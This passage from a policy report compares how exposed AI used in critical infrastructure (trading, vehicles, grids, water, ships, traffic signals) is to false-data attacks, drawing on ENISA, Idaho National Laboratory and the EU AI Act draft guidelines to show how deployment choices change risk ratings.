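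Trading is probably the most exposed, ahead of cars. False news has already moved markets, while the road tests described earlier were run by researchers and caused no crashes. A criminal could also profit by betting on the price swing before publishing the false report, but it is less clear what anyone would gain from making a stranger's car misread a sign.

A ranking by deaths depends on whether one death or many at once matters more. Automated vehicles are probably the most likely to kill someone, because their input is open to outsiders and a wrong decision at speed leaves almost no time to recover. Insulin pumps would also move up, since one wrong dose can be fatal, and trading would rank last.

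If the main concern is a single event that kills hundreds of people, ships and aircraft come first, because one ferry or airliner can carry that many and outsiders already falsify position data. Grid control rooms probably come second. A long blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment or heating, though the number would depend on the weather and how quickly power returned. Water treatment has a similar worst case, but an attacker would first need to find a plant where AI has enough authority to contaminate the supply.

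The order changes if the systems are ranked by how easily harm could spread across borders. Trading comes first, followed by ships and aircraft, control rooms, and telecom networks. News reaches traders worldwide, satellite interference affects ships of many countries at once, and European grids share power lines. Many phone networks and stock exchanges also set their clocks by navigation satellites, so false satellite signals could affect them. Vehicles and batteries rank lower than before because their failures would cross borders only through a shared model or data feed.

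Using AI in one control room could also affect others. Stewart and colleagues cite a RAND study that found operators' decisions can conflict if some have AI assistance and others don't. An attacker who misled one country's AI might therefore cause problems for neighbouring countries that don't use AI.

### How the EU's cybersecurity agency ranks sectors

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) compares sectors every year. *ENISA NIS360* (Skritaite, Philippou and Komzaite-Kraujale, 2026) rates each sector's criticality and maturity. Criticality depends on how digital the sector is, how much an incident would harm society and the economy, and how soon people would feel the effects. Maturity is how well the sector manages cyber risk, and covers its laws and supervisors as well as its companies.

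The most critical sectors include banking, electricity, aviation, space, telecoms, cloud services and data centres. ENISA also identifies a "risk zone" of sectors whose maturity is below average and too low for how critical they are. The zone currently contains health, railways, shipping, drinking water, waste water, space, public administration and the companies that manage other organisations' computers. Road transport is outside the zone, with low to moderate criticality and moderate maturity.

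For water and roads, ENISA's assessment is almost the reverse of the ratings in the table. ENISA places water in its risk zone, but water has one of the lowest ratings in the table. Automated vehicles have the highest rating, although ENISA is not very concerned about roads.

Most of the disagreement comes from measuring different dangers. ENISA assesses how well a sector can handle cyberattacks of every kind, but not how much authority AI has. According to Skritaite and colleagues, water companies mostly react to problems as they arise, are short of resources and run a lot of old equipment. Those weaknesses help an intruder take over a pump directly, as attackers did in Minnesota. They would also help someone falsify sensor readings, but that matters for the table only where a learned model relies on those readings.

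Good cybersecurity also protects less against false data that arrives without a break-in. ENISA ranks banking among its most mature sectors, yet a bank with excellent network security can still run a program that trades on a false headline. A carmaker can secure all its computers, and its cars can still misread a road sign that someone has put a sticker on.

The two rankings agree more closely on aviation and electricity. ENISA considers both highly critical, and aviation and the transmission grid have the top score for severity in the table. ENISA also raised its score for space this year because other sectors increasingly depend on it, which fits the wide effects of false satellite signals.

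ENISA's ranking has limits even for its own purpose. A sector can enter the risk zone because others improved, which Skritaite and colleagues give as one reason why railways, drinking water and waste water are now in it. The ratings also rely partly on what companies report about themselves. For example, cloud and data-centre companies indicated that they regularly test their plans for handling incidents, but the supervising authorities said inspections do not show this.

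### How an American laboratory ranks AI on the grid

Idaho National Laboratory's ranking is more relevant to the question because it compares uses of AI instead of sectors. Stewart and colleagues considered 11 uses of AI on the electricity grid and ten kinds of attack, from false inputs to model theft. They judged the consequences by criteria such as the size and length of an outage, the danger to life and the cost.

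In one set of examples, the consequences of false data are lowest for predicting which equipment needs maintenance, moderate to high for locating faults, and highest for autonomous control of the grid. False frequency readings, for instance, could lead the AI to disconnect part of the grid or reconnect it at the wrong moment.

This ranking supports rating systems separately, since uses within one company range from the lowest level to the highest. It differs from the table, which puts transmission control rooms below batteries, because the laboratory rated what would happen if an attack succeeded on an autonomous system, while the table covers control rooms where AI mostly advises. If AI switched power lines by itself, the two rankings would largely agree.

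The laboratory's analysis also describes how false readings could cause the software that coordinates batteries and solar panels to overload some equipment and leave the rest underused. Another entry, which seems to be under the wrong heading, describes false thermostat or occupancy data disrupting attempts to reduce demand. Stewart and colleagues present these as possible consequences, not as test results. They add that the same use of AI could have moderately serious consequences at one utility and very serious ones at another.

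### What the EU AI Act counts as high-risk

The EU AI Act's high-risk list covers AI used as a safety component of infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit this to AI that directly protects the infrastructure from physical damage that could hurt people or property, and only where a national government has identified the infrastructure's operator as critical.

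The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, shows where this leaves particular systems:

| System | Counts as high-risk | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support critical decisions, such as shutdowns | Forecasting demand or grid imbalances, warning of likely outages |
| Water | Monitoring pressure, predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
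| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to match traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing anything |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres | Predicting network load, optimising the network |

The table and the Commission differ most on traffic signals, which have the lowest score in the table but appear among the Commission's high-risk examples. The Commission is concerned about collisions between crossing streams of traffic, blocked ambulances and gridlock. The low score is based on the assumption that AI only suggests timings and that a separate device prevents crossing streams from getting a green light at the same time. The score should be much higher for a city that lets AI control that device.

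Automated trading has a high rating but is not on the Act's list of infrastructure uses, which concerns physical danger. Automated vehicles are not on it either, because "road traffic" there means managing roads. Separate laws cover cars, aircraft and trains, so a system's absence from the list is weak evidence that lawmakers consider it safe.

Software for batteries and flexible demand may be a more serious gap. Its main purpose is usually to save money or balance supply and demand, so it would probably count as optimisation, which the draft excludes, and the company that runs it might not be on a government's list of critical operators. Yet the software sends commands without approval, and false data could make thousands of devices act together.

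The Commission's treatment of forecasts shows why the law and the table can differ. It accepts that a faulty forecast of grid imbalances could mislead operators and traders and affect the grid's stability, but excludes such forecasts because the link to harm is indirect. An attack with false data can cause harm indirectly in the same way.

The Act's general definition of a safety component also covers systems whose failure would endanger people or property. It is unclear how regulators will reconcile this with the narrower test for infrastructure. The guidelines were also only a draft when the Commission consulted on them from 19 May to 23 June 2026 (William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

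The draft law and the table both give weight to independent safety layers. Under the draft, regulators must consider whether a backup that directly protects the infrastructure could prevent the harm. A mechanical float would count in a water tower's favor under both the law and the table.

### Changes in deployment that would alter each rating

Most of the ratings depend more on how operators use AI than on the infrastructure. For each system, the table lists the change that would probably matter most and the new total. Some changes affect several scores at once. For example, letting AI switch power lines without approval gives it more authority and leaves no time for a person to intervene.

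| System | Change | New total and rating |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles | A separate emergency brake follows fixed rules and has its own sensors | 108, moderate |
| Automated trading | Programs wait for a person to confirm important news | 72, moderate |
| Flexible demand and batteries | Each device refuses commands that would overload the local cable | 72, moderate |
| Ships and aircraft | A learned autopilot steers by satellite position while the crew only supervises | 324, high |
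| Transmission control rooms | AI switches power lines without approval | 162, high |
| Telecom networks | AI reconfigures the public network without approval | 162, high |
| Hospitals and medical devices | One online service with a learned model sets insulin doses for many patients | 144, high |
| Rail control | AI reroutes trains without a dispatcher | 54, moderate |
| Water treatment | AI sets chemical doses itself, partly from an outside supplier's data | 72, moderate |
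| Traffic signals | Learned controllers set the lights using radio messages from cars | 27, low |

Ships and aircraft would become the most exposed systems if they used learned autopilots, because the AI would be steering by data that outsiders already falsify. Rail's exposure would rise much less, since conventional signalling would still keep trains apart if the AI chose a bad route. Traffic signals would remain low on the list even if outsiders could feed them data and the AI's commands took effect instantly, as long as a separate device still prevented conflicting green lights.

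Commercial pressure mostly favours giving AI more authority. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a forecast that air traffic will grow by 2% a year, faster than the current system can handle. The three changes that would lower a rating all have drawbacks, such as extra sensors, slower trades or less flexible batteries, so companies may not make them unless a regulator or insurer requires it.

Keeping AI out of these systems also has drawbacks. Stewart and colleagues gave their highest rating to the consequences of not using it for fault detection, because slower detection could mean longer outages and more fires from damaged lines. They rated the consequences of going without autonomous grid control as only moderate. On their ratings, a utility could gain a lot by letting AI find faults while leaving the switching to people.
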